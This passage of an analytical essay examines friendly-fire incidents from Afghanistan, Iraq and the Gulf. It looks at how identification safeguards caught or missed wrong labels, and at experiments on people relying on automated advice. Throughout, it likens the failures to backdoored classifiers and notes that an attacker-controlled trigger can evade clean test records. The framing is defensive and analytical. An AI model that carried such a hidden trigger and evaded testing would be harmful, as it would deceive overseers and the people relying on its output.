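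Subtracting the team's coordinates from the target's would have caught the mistake, because the two should have been about two kilometres apart and were the same. The B-52's crew could have made this check only if they knew where the team was. After that, little could have stopped the bomb, which steers to coordinates and does not detect what it is about to hit. It is unclear which checks people made, because Loeb's source was an unnamed senior defence official, and in March 2002 US Central Command, which ran the war, had still not explained how the coordinates got mixed up.

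### A camera that could not see the strobes

On 9 June 2014 a B-1B bomber supported American and Afghan soldiers who were under fire near Arghandab, Afghanistan. Six had moved to higher ground without telling their commander, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor communications, JTAC's mistake led to friendly fire deaths*. The commander and the airman directing the strike mistook their muzzle flashes on the ridge for insurgent fire. The bomber dropped two 500-pound bombs and killed all six men, five Americans and an Afghan.

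The soldiers wore infrared strobes to identify themselves as friendly. The strobes are invisible to the naked eye but can be seen from the air with suitable equipment. The airman on the ground reminded the bomber's crew more than once that all friendly troops were wearing them, and the crew replied that it could pick them out, according to Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan 'friendly fire' incident*. The crew saw no strobes on the ridge through the bomber's Sniper pod, a high-definition targeting camera that cannot detect infrared strobes. The crew also tried night-vision goggles, but those could pick up the strobes only within about 7,000 metres, according to Air Force Times' *B-1B bombs killed U.S. soldiers after location mix-up* (2014).

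The investigators found that the ground team had chosen the target "based solely" on the crew's report that there were no friendly strobes there, a phrase that The Washington Times (2014) quotes. The value of that report can be worked out with Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that the men on the ridge were enemies after the crew had looked:

odds after = odds before × P(no strobe seen | enemy) ÷ P(no strobe seen | friend)

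Suppose, with invented numbers, that the men on the ridge were equally likely to be friends or enemies, and that a pod able to see strobes would miss a friend's strobe one time in 20. Seeing no strobe would then multiply the odds that the men were enemies by 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, and the crew could be about 95 per cent sure that they were. The real pod would show no strobe whether the men were friends or enemies, so the odds stayed even, although the crew and the ground team believed they had made a strong check.

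A post in the aviators' forum thread *Why not the B-1 instead of the A-10* (2014), apparently quoting the investigation, describes the belief as "pervasive" among Air Force aviators, strike controllers and many ground units, and adds that the relevant publications did not mention the limit. A second crew or controller would therefore probably have agreed with the first. The F-15E, the A-10 and several versions of the F-16 also used the pod. According to *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018), when a television report in late 2017 or early 2018 reopened the question of the bomber's suitability, B-1 crews replied that the limit came from the pod and was not specific to their aircraft.

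Major General Jeffrey Harrigian, who led the investigation, blamed the team's poor understanding of its equipment, along with its tactics and communication. Burns (2014), in *Miscommunication blamed for deadly U.S. mistake in Afghanistan*, put communication first. The six men had moved unannounced, and the airman on the ground told the crew that the nearest friendly troops were 300 metres from the target. But people under fire often lose track of one another, and the strobes were meant for that situation. The pod's limit matters more than these errors because it removed the one check that could have made up for them.

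### Black Hawks that looked like Hinds

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying allied officers and Kurdish representatives for Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition mission that protected Iraq's Kurds and barred Iraqi aircraft from the north of the country. GAO, the US Congress's investigative office, reviewed the Air Force inquiry and interviewed more than 160 people for its report *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

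The F-15s had the job of clearing the no-fly zone of hostile aircraft before anybody else entered it. Their radars detected slow, low contacts that did not respond to IFF challenges, so each pilot made a single pass to look. The lead pilot's look lasted three or four seconds, by his own estimate, and his wingman's two or three. The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet-designed attack helicopter that Iraq flew. He saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He later accepted that Hinds could have been Syrian or Iranian, but said he had assumed these were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq.

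The usual explanation for the misidentification is that the Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on small wings, where a Hind carries weapons. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, reports that none of the Black Hawk pictures in the pilots' training showed these tanks. The Army had supplied the helicopter photographs and taken them from the ground, whereas a fighter pilot sees a helicopter from above. Air Force pilots had also received very little training on Army helicopters. In machine-learning terms, the training data lacked both the configuration and the viewpoint that the pilots met over Iraq. This is much closer to an ordinary error on an unfamiliar input than to a backdoor.

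It is not clear how much the tanks contributed. The accident board commissioned a film in which an F-15 approached a Black Hawk from various heights, distances and directions. The board's president concluded that the pilots were unlikely to have made out the helicopters' markings at the speeds, heights and distances they had flown. That finding would also apply to a Black Hawk without tanks. To isolate the effect of the tanks, somebody would have to film the same passes with and without them and show the films to pilots who did not know which helicopter was which. The F-15 pilots' explanations are weak evidence, because they gave them while facing possible criminal charges and, as Leveson and colleagues point out, changed them in the week after the shootdown.

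Something like an unplanned trigger is easier to find in the work of the AWACS, the radar aircraft controlling the coalition's flights from over Turkey. The AWACS had one controller for aircraft travelling to and from the no-fly zone and another for aircraft inside it. Controllers should have handed the helicopters over at the boundary, but the Black Hawks usually stayed near the edge of the zone and soon left, so crews had stopped doing this. In *Friendly Fire*, his book on the shootdown, Scott Snook calls this kind of gradual departure from written procedure "practical drift". The shortcut did no harm until the day the helicopters went deep into the zone. Then the controller responsible for the zone did not know they were there, and the controller who had their track thought they were still near the boundary. The pilots had reported that they were bound for "Lima", a code name for the town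 of Irbil, but the controller did not know the code and did not look it up. Any helicopter flight that went that far into the zone would have had the same problem.

In the mountains the helicopters' radar returns and IFF replies faded, and the "H" that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS screens. A surveillance officer tried to ask a senior colleague about the lost symbol by placing an arrow on the colleague's display. The colleague did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. The crew had never worked together apart from one simulator session, which did not list Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft. Two experienced people were on board to help them, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area, where he read and slept.

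The lead pilot twice reported his contacts to the AWACS. The first time, the controllers replied that they had nothing at that location. The second time, a controller confirmed a radar return there but did not mention that it might be friendly. GAO's timeline makes this hard to excuse. The AWACS began receiving scattered IFF replies from the Black Hawks about seven minutes before the shootdown. The replies became more frequent over three minutes and were then continuous for two. The crew could tell the fighters and helicopters apart on their screens until the last two minutes, when the aircraft were too close together.

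The F-15s' own IFF failure is hard to explain. The Black Hawks were sending the wrong code in Mode I, a general identification signal. There was one code for inside the zone and another for outside, but their crews routinely used the outside code everywhere, and nobody had told them this was wrong. The board's president concluded that the wrong code had kept the F-15s from getting a reply. GAO judged this mistaken because, on several of the attempts the lead pilot described, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. The Black Hawks were also sending the correct code in Mode II.

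The encrypted Mode IV signal should have shown whether the helicopters were friendly. On the day of the attack, the lead pilot said he had at first received a friendly Mode IV reply. Nine days later he testified that it had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment fault. Technicians found nothing wrong with the lead aircraft's interrogator. One helicopter's transponder had burned up completely. Tests on the remains of the other showed that it had been switched on but could not establish whether it was fully working. The board had 137 witnesses and 25 volumes of evidence, but neither it nor GAO could explain the missing replies. Even an investigation with extensive evidence may therefore fail to trace one wrong output to its cause.

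The F-15 pilots did not need to decide quickly. The helicopters were slow and posed no threat to the fighters, and the official directing the day's flying from the ground said that the F-15s had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and come back before the helicopters could have left the zone. The rules required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the airborne command element, an officer on the AWACS with the authority to stop an engagement. Officials told GAO that they had written the rules this way to slow things down. The pilots did not make the report. The officer knew of the intercept but did not step in because he did not think the pilots had committed to shooting, and he was surprised by how quickly they acted.

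A week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored the same kind of officer when he told them to break off an intercept. A commander then reminded the F-15 representative that the officer's word was final. The operation's overall commander thought rivalry also played a part, because F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous fighter kill and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. This motive is plausible, but nobody can test it.

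The last check also failed. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds, and the wingman answered "Tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement, but the wingman said afterwards that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

Major Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* emphasizes training in the rules. The Air Force maintained that the pilots had acted within the rules of engagement, and Eflein replies that if so, the rules may have been seriously deficient. GAO's evidence suggests instead that the rules contained a good safeguard that the F-15 pilots did not use, though GAO thought it difficult to predict whether a call to the officer would have changed the outcome.

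### An orange panel and a muzzle flash

In late March 2003 two American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a British armoured convoy near Basra and killed Lance Corporal Matty Hull. The British defence analysts Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) count 33 British deaths in the main phase of the Iraq war, six of them, including Hull's, from friendly fire. The convoy's vehicles carried orange panels to show aircraft that they were friendly. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported from the inquest that the pilots mistook the panels for Iraqi missile launchers.

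The pilots mistook the orange panels that should have protected the convoy for missile launchers. This was worse than not seeing the panels at all, because an unmarked vehicle might have left the pilots in doubt. But the panels do not meet the definition of an unplanned trigger. If orange panels regularly looked like missile launchers from the air, pilots would have attacked many more convoys than they did. Something about these pilots on this pass made the difference. The US investigators listed mental and physical overload, ineffective communication and failure to recognise the panels, according to doc.surf's *190th Fighter Squadron, Blues and Royals friendly fire incident*.

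The pilots could have asked controllers on the ground for clearance, but the British board of inquiry found that they had not. Instead, one pilot authorised the other to attack, and the two were about as independent of each other as the lead pilot and his wingman over Iraq in 1994. The coroner thought they should also have flown lower to look again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soldier's death under U.S. fire called criminal*. He called the killing unlawful and saw no evidence that the pilots had acted in self-defence. The American inquiry called it a "tragic accident", and senior defence officials cleared both men although the investigators had recommended action against them. The two countries reached different verdicts on blame but agreed on what the pilots had misread.

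The issue at Tarnak Farm, a firing range 4.5 kilometres south of Kandahar airfield, was self-defence. On the night of 17 April 2002, Canadian infantry were practising there with live ammunition when two American F-16s passed on their way to refuel. The Canadian Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002) gives an almost second-by-second account. An AWACS aircraft was relaying instructions to the pilots.

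| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| about 21:21 | The pilots see fire from the ground and report it |
| 21:23:34 | The wingman asks to attack with his cannon |
| 21:23:42 | Controllers tell the pilots to stand by |
| 21:23:45 | The lead pilot reminds the wingman to make sure that the target is not friendly |
| 21:24:50 | The Canadians fire their last anti-tank round |
| 21:25:00 | Controllers order "hold fire" and ask for details |
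| 21:25:04 | The wingman reports men and an artillery piece firing at the aircraft, and claims self-defence |
| 21:25:39 | The wingman releases a 500-pound laser-guided bomb |
| 21:26:01 | The bomb hits the edge of the ditch where the Canadians are |
| 21:26:11 | Controllers order the pilots to disengage: "Friendlies Kandahar" |

The bomb killed four soldiers and injured eight. The order to hold fire came 39 seconds before its release, and the correct identification came 32 seconds after. Controllers in the Kandahar tower already knew that the Canadians were firing on the range. They had told them to stop at 20:35 while an aircraft came in, and let them resume at 20:51. But the controllers were not talking to the F-16s, and the information took about five minutes from the first report to reach the pilots.

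The flashes are a poor candidate for a backdoor trigger. They were real, and a pilot at night could reasonably wonder whether someone was shooting at the aircraft, but the lead pilot saw the same fire and thought, at least for a moment, of friendly troops. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry also found that the Canadians' weapons posed no threat at the height the aircraft had been flying, and that the soldiers had done nothing wrong. US Central Command's account, in DVIDS's *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*, gives the same order of events.

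The controllers' two instructions were proper checks and arrived in time, but the claim of self-defence overrode them, much as the "anti-radiation missile" label did for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. In both cases the rules relied on the person under threat to know that the threat was real. That is sensible when the threat is real, but it also lets a false label that triggers self-defence cancel every check that depends on waiting. An Air Force hearing officer later recommended against courts-martial for the two pilots (U.S. Air Force, *Friendly fire hearing officer recommends against courts-martial*, 2003).

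### How far the comparison with a backdoor goes

Gadsden and Outteridge apply an idea from the psychologist James Reason to friendly fire. Every system contains latent factors that usually cause no trouble, and an accident happens when active factors complete the chain of causes. The Sniper pod's inability to detect strobes was a latent factor, and a backdoor would be one too.

The pod very closely resembles a backdoored classifier. It never showed friendly strobes, whether or not they were there. If crews checked 1,000 spots and friendly troops were at five of them, the pod would be right 995 times, a clean accuracy of 100 per cent on the spots without friendly troops, and wrong on the other five, an attack success rate of 100 per cent. Crews would see years of correct results, which may be why the belief that the pod could detect strobes survived from 2006, when the Air Force asked for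 it on the B-1, until 2014. The GPS unit behaved similarly, giving good coordinates until somebody changed the batteries.

No attacker chose these conditions, so a good safety record is some evidence of how a device will perform in them. Batteries run down and soldiers move to higher ground in the ordinary course of operations. If a device has met such a condition many times and has never failed, its users can put a rough limit on how often it will fail. A standard rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, so 1,000 looks at known friendly strobes without a miss would suggest a miss rate under 0.3 per cent. The rule assumes that the trials resemble future use. An attacker who controls when the trigger appears can keep it out of every trial, so the limit need not hold once the trigger is used.

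The conditions were also simple to find and fix once somebody knew where to look. A soldier with a strobe on a runway and a crew overhead with a pod could have found the pod's limit in an evening. Commanders began making changes within 24 hours after the Black Hawks were shot down. They put helicopter flight times on the daily schedule, required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode IV worked before it entered the zone, fitted radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades. These remedies work because a person can describe the fault in a sentence. Triggers that researchers plant in neural networks can be much harder to describe, even for somebody who has access to the model.

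People can know about a fault long before it is fixed, however. Six months before the shootdown, the Black Hawk pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radars onto them too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters, according to a book by a victim's mother, cited by Leveson and colleagues. Black Hawk crews got the radios only after 26 people had died. Accidental faults can also stay hidden for years, even when witnesses are willing to talk.

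Reviewers risk finding triggers everywhere. An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 separate mistakes in the Black Hawk case, and someone looking back could treat almost any of them as decisive. The best protection is to ask whether the condition would produce the same error again with other people in the same roles. The GPS unit and the pod would, and so would the gap between the AWACS controllers, as long as nobody broke with custom. The fuel tanks might, but the orange panels and the muzzle flashes probably would not.

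In all five cases, investigators could question the people involved. An airman can remember changing a battery, and the bomber's crew could explain that they had looked for strobes and believed the pod would show them. Someone who had built the pod could presumably have said at any time that it would not. With a planted trigger, only the person who planted it knows the condition that activates it, and that person has a reason to hide it.

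## Near misses and exercises: what caught the errors

Nearly all the cases so far ended with a missile or bomb hitting the wrong target, so they provide much more evidence about checks that failed than about checks that work. Errors that somebody stopped are harder to find because they leave no wreckage and seldom lead to an inquiry. Even when there is an inquiry, the useful part may stay secret, as with the third aircraft that the Gettysburg tracked but did not fire on. The public record includes only a handful of errors that were caught, some only partially, and exercises add a few more.

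### One airliner, two ships

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was neutral, so this was not friendly fire, but the crew made the same kind of mistake. Officers on a second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), is unusually reliable about what the equipment showed because the Vincennes recorded its radar data and console actions.

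The Vincennes, which had the Aegis combat system, was in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. Ships were under standing instructions to treat any track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". About three minutes after take-off, an operator checking the aircraft's transponder saw a military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner never sent that code. The operator's equipment listened for replies from a set distance, which somebody had to change by hand as the target moved. The distance was probably still set to the airfield, where the equipment could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large display.

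From then on, the crew's reports diverged from the computers' data. This table compares the ship's recordings from around the time of launch with the message it sent afterwards.

| | Recorded data | Crew's report |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Only the mode that civil aircraft use | That mode and the F-14's military code |

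Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap. They thought crew members who were already sure of an attack had unconsciously altered the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, gives a simpler explanation for the height. The American ships first gave the airliner two track numbers, 4474 and 4131, and the computers kept the second. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about 4474, somebody told him, correctly, that it was descending at 450 knots. Fogarty did not draw this conclusion, but his timeline fits it. About two minutes before launch, one console operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots.

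Poor displays made either mistake easier. The large screens did not show height. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software design contributes to military accidents, quotes an engineer who had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. But the small readout on each console showed the correct height. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had one directly in front of him and did not check it. He later said he had no reason to doubt the people reporting.

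One officer on the Vincennes caught the error. About three minutes before the shot, he watched the track climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Rogers and the adviser. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it, but nobody followed up. By then several people had repeated "F-14" over the ship's internal voice network. Listeners might have heard these reports as several confirmations, though most seem to go back to one reading on one display. Another sailor had looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was 27 minutes late, and Dubai and Bandar Abbas are in different time zones.

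The Sides was about 18 miles to the east and had heard the Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14. One of her sailors read the aircraft's transponder code and height and took it for a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. He and a colleague said they had reported this, but the officer they named did not remember hearing it. According to Cox, Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had a missile radar pointed at the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, but this aircraft did not. Fogarty's report gives four reasons why Carlson judged it no threat: its distance from the Sides at the closest point, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals from it, and precedent. Carlson noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

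These grounds do not quite identify the aircraft. The F-14's weakness against ships is a reason not to fear an F-14, and an aircraft that was no danger to the Sides might still have been a danger to the Vincennes. Cox writes that Carlson concluded it was an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture from its more powerful radar. An account published by the U.S. Naval Institute says he pieced it together only as the wreckage came down. So he may have become more certain afterwards, but he did doubt the F-14 label at the time.

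The Sides tracked the airliner for about six minutes, but Fogarty's timeline puts Carlson's judgement in the last minute or so before Rogers turned the firing key. Some three minutes before the shot, the squadron commander had put the Sides under Rogers's tactical control. Carlson would have had about a minute to contradict a senior captain in a better-equipped ship over a busy radio. He was right partly because he was outside the gunfight and had nothing to defend. His silence shows that a second crew is not a safeguard if it assumes the first knows better and so doesn't speak up.

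Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that correcting the F-14 label would have made little difference, since the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crowe's point holds for the F-14 label alone, but a climbing aircraft on an airline route, with somebody nearby saying that it looked civilian, would have given Rogers more reason to doubt that it was hostile.

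Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off because the aircraft was giving off no fighter radar signals, and turned the key when it was about 11 miles away. In the extra minute and a half or so, he received only the false reports that it was descending. When he asked the task force commander for approval, the commander told him to warn the aircraft first. The commander had no usable live data link and relied on the Vincennes's label for the aircraft. The warnings went out on distress frequencies, not on the air traffic control frequencies that the airliner's pilot was using. The first missile hit 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key, including 21 seconds in flight, and nobody tried to stop it.

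### False missiles on Patriot screens

Robert Riggs, a television reporter from Dallas, was embedded with a Patriot unit during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Register's *Patriot missile* reproduces his account to CBS that crews were seeing incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist, and that at other times the system labelled American aircraft as ballistic missiles. Everyone in his command post was staring at the screens when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

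This is the clearest account of someone outside a Patriot crew stepping in, but it gives few details. Riggs did not identify the target, and his quoted words do not establish how close the crew was to firing or what the technician knew. Raytheon's staff may have recognised a fault that soldiers could not, but that is a guess. The warning clearly came from someone with a different source of information, who had to deliver it on foot.

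CBS also reported that the system sometimes corrected its own false targets and sometimes did not. This supports the British inquiry's view that waiting would probably have changed the Tornado's label. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, three minutes passed between that label and the Tornado's destruction. The site also confirms that the lead Tornado, which landed safely, had a working transponder, so IFF probably caught an error in its case, though this has received little notice.

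Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, pointed to a check the crew could have made without outside help. He told The Register that the only anti-radiation missile in the area flew at about Mach 2, while the Tornado could have been flying at no more than about Mach 0.8. A crew that compared the track's speed with its label would have had reason to hesitate. The software's broad criteria may have accepted the lower speed. Postol's comparison would also be useful against a backdoored classifier, because tampering with the label does not change the track's speed or height. It would not have exposed the ballistic missile that never existed, because that track was itself false.

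Postol also inferred from the British findings that the Patriot battery's data recorder had not been running. If he was right, investigators had to rely on what the crew remembered seeing. The Vincennes case suggests how risky that is, since four of the ship's crew believed they had seen or heard of a descent that the tapes rule out.

### The frigate Hessen

In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen misidentified an American drone in the Red Sea and fired on it. Nobody caught the error before launch, and the drone survived only because the ship's missiles failed. The incident belongs with the shootdowns in any estimate of how often identification fails, although a tally of outcomes would count it as a near miss. It doesn't show designers how to prevent another such error.

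### What exercises had already found

In the early 1990s the American services tested whether fighters and ground-based missiles such as Patriot could share one zone of airspace. According to a Defense Science Board task force (1996), "fratricide" in these exercises exceeded 30 per cent in some cases. The task force did not explain what this was a percentage of, and it warned against taking the figure seriously in absolute terms because the crews were trying a complicated procedure that nobody had practised. The result led to yearly joint identification tests, starting in September 1995.

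The same task force reported that ground forces identified targets significantly better after the Army's National Training Center began paying more attention to target identification in its exercises. The task force published no numbers, and soldiers naturally take more care when they know instructors are watching for friendly fire. Still, it expected training to work faster than any other remedy.

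Patriot's problems were on record well before 2003. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* cites an Army briefing on the lessons of the war, which stated that exercises and tests in the region had shown that crews positively identified too few aircraft. The briefing said one cause, which gets worse as the sky fills up, was that an aircraft's transponder cannot reply to every radar when too many send it identification signals. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, said that joint tests in the early 1990s had exposed communication problems in identifying friend and foe, and that fixing them "clearly was not a priority".

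The briefing added that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become less skilled at tracking everything else in the sky. It recommended keeping batteries connected to a higher headquarters and running them manually. According to *Machine Failing*, pilots already feared flying through airspace Patriot was watching because its radars so often locked on to them. Those lock-ons were small near misses that together could have served as a warning. The Defense Science Board (2005) was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed IFF after so many exercises with poor results.

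Later tests suggest that the repair was still incomplete in 2016. DOT&E's *Patriot*, an entry in its annual report for that year, describes trials of a new software version between July 2015 and July 2016. In the ground trials, which used simulated interceptors and mostly simulated targets, Patriot did not always detect or classify targets properly. The new software also sent too many IFF queries and identified targets less well than the previous version. The Army changed the software and planned to check the fix in the next round of tests. The training software sometimes produced spurious alerts, which made it harder for crews to learn which alerts to believe. User tests of three earlier versions had each found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

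Some of the test office's older recommendations were still open. It wanted the Army to test Patriot in joint and coalition exercises with many kinds of aircraft, to launch some targets unannounced, and to use test units with an ordinary mix of skill. It also wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the weapon that Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for. The Army had postponed that test until 2021 because it had no suitable target. Thirteen years after the shootdown, it was still relying on models and simulations that no such flight test had validated.

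The details are in classified reports, and the public record does not show how often Patriot misidentifies friendly aircraft. The open recommendations matter as much as the faults. If a crew knows when the target will appear and few friendly aircraft are flying, it has little chance to make the mistake that killed the Tornado's crew, so a clean result from such a test would be little evidence that crews avoid that mistake.

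### Three kinds of evidence before a shot

The air war of 1991 has the strongest record. Allied fighter pilots needed three things before firing at an aircraft they had not identified by eye: no friendly reply to an IFF query; a positive sign that the aircraft was hostile, such as its radar emissions; and confirmation from an outside source such as an AWACS. The Defense Science Board task force of 1996 reported that friendly fire destroyed no aircraft in that war.

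Each requirement covered a weakness in another. A friendly jet might not answer IFF because its transponder was broken, but a broken transponder would not make it emit an enemy's radar signals. Those signals could mislead where both sides flew the same type of aircraft, but a controller who had followed the aircraft since take-off might still know which side it was on. A backdoored classifier for recognising enemy aircraft could have falsely met only one of the three requirements.

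The rule kept Navy and Marine F/A-18s out of some of the air fighting because they lacked the equipment to satisfy it, and the Pentagon later planned to spend more than $200 million fitting IFF interrogators to 450 of them. The rule also succeeded in large part because Iraq's air force posed so little threat that commanders could keep ground and ship missiles under tight restrictions. The task force thought friendly fire from those missiles could have become a serious problem if Iraqi aircraft had forced commanders to loosen the restrictions. A force facing hundreds of incoming drones could not wait for three sources on each.

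### Why casualty rates are hard to compare

It is hard to judge from the available figures whether safeguards have made friendly fire rarer, because the figures don't all measure the same thing. The usual starting point is the Office of Technology Assessment's figure of 24 per cent for 1991. The 1996 task force counted 35 American friendly-fire deaths in one part of its report and 34 in another, and attributed 23 of the 34 to ground weapons and 11 to weapons fired from the air. It put the historical share at 10 to 20 per cent, but that figure combines deaths and injuries. For Britain in the main phase of the 2003 war, Gadsden and Outteridge counted six friendly-fire deaths out of 33, or 18 per cent.

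These percentages fall when the enemy kills more people, even if troops get no better at telling friend from foe. Iraqi forces killed few Americans in 1991. Had they killed 1,000, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 3 per cent of the total. Roadside bombs killed many of the troops who died in the long campaigns that followed in Iraq and Afghanistan, which would also push the share down.

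The numbers are also small. Six deaths in 33 are statistically compatible with an underlying share of about 7 to 35 per cent, and the real uncertainty is wider because one mistake often kills several people. Modern weapons and surveillance have also made it easier to establish who fired, as the task force observed, so some of the difference between old wars and recent ones is due to better detection.

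The choice of denominator also matters. Patriot's friendly-fire rate was tiny per sortie, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called its rate per engagement "unacceptable." The most useful rate for judging a safeguard would be the share of false hostile labels that somebody caught before firing. Nobody can calculate that from casualty lists, because they don't include caught errors.

The same gap makes it hard to measure the benefit of position-tracking systems, which show each vehicle or aircraft where the others are. In 1996 supporters of better shared positions for ground forces called them a "90% solution", and supporters of a dedicated IFF system for vehicles called theirs the "100% solution". Both were slogans in a funding argument, and the task force wanted a proper trial before anybody chose. After the 2003 war the Army reportedly sped up its own system, Blue Force Tracking. The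 idea is sound, but measuring its effect would require similar units to fight similar actions with and without the equipment, which only an exercise could arrange. A crew may also not notice that such a system has failed. The Gettysburg's crew believed that the link reporting friendly positions was working when it was not.

### Safeguards and the errors they met

A check is independent of the first label if it could still give the right answer when that label is wrong. The table applies this test to seven safeguards, using cases from this section and the preceding ones. "Worked" means the safeguard stopped or probably stopped an attack, or at least produced the right answer.

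| Safeguard | Where it worked | Where it was present and failed | Independence of the first label |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | Probably the lead Tornado, 2003; one of the three requirements in 1991 | Second Tornado (silent transponder); Gettysburg (missing replies); Vincennes (another aircraft's reply) | High for a friendly reply; low for silence that the software has already counted |
| Second sensor | Hostile-signature requirement, 1991 | Arghandab, 2014 (camera could not see strobes); Vincennes (Rogers discounted the lack of radar signals) | High if it measures something different and can detect a friend |
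| Second crew | Sides reached the right judgement but did not send it | Wingman over Iraq, 1994; A-10 pair, 2003 | Low once the crew has heard the label or assumes the other crew knows better |
| Outside information | Raytheon technician, 2003, on one reporter's account; AWACS requirement, 1991 | Controllers over Iraq, 1994; Vincennes's timetable and task force commander | High if the source has its own data; none if it repeats the shooter's report |
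| Delay | Patriot sometimes corrected false targets by itself, 2003 | Vincennes (only worse information arrived); Tarnak Farm, 2002 (claim of self-defence) | None by itself; it gives other evidence time to arrive |
| Withdrawn firing authority | Patriot after the F/A-18 shootdown, 2003, at the cost of missile defence | Standby order, 2003 ("ready" released a missile) | Complete, because it blocks true and false labels alike |
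| Abort in flight | No documented case | F/A-18 shootdown, 2003; Vincennes (21 seconds of flight, no attempt) | Depends on new evidence arriving within seconds |

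## Experiments on people using an identification aid

Experiments can show how many people would follow the same wrong label, which an inquiry into one attack cannot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one of the experiments closest to a choice between friend and foe. In May 2025, the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or under and had some university education.

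### Advice that people could check

Participants saw a series of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an adversary, based on wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They received feedback in five practice rounds. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were only partly visible. After they answered, a supposed team member gave its own identification, and they could keep their answer or change it. The researchers presented this adviser as an AI algorithm in some rounds and a human analyst in others, and described it either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing. They chose at random whether its advice was right, so it was right about half the time.

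The main results are for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where anyone who looked again could work out the answer. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both figures understate the danger because they are shares of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Even these rates include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. If they did about as well in the test, wrong advice led cadets to abandon roughly one in ten of their right answers and the public roughly one in three.

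Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI account for the gap, but they accept that they cannot prove it. The gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. However, the cadets, unlike the public, took part for a small course credit, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The larger weakness is that cadets answering a survey are not under missile attack or accountable to a crew.

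Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) had surveyed 9,000 adults using the same task, and the 702 civilians came from that sample. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a little knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. This measure includes changes that corrected a mistake, so it shows how much the advice influenced people but not how much harm it did. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would average 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice.

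### Advice that people could not check

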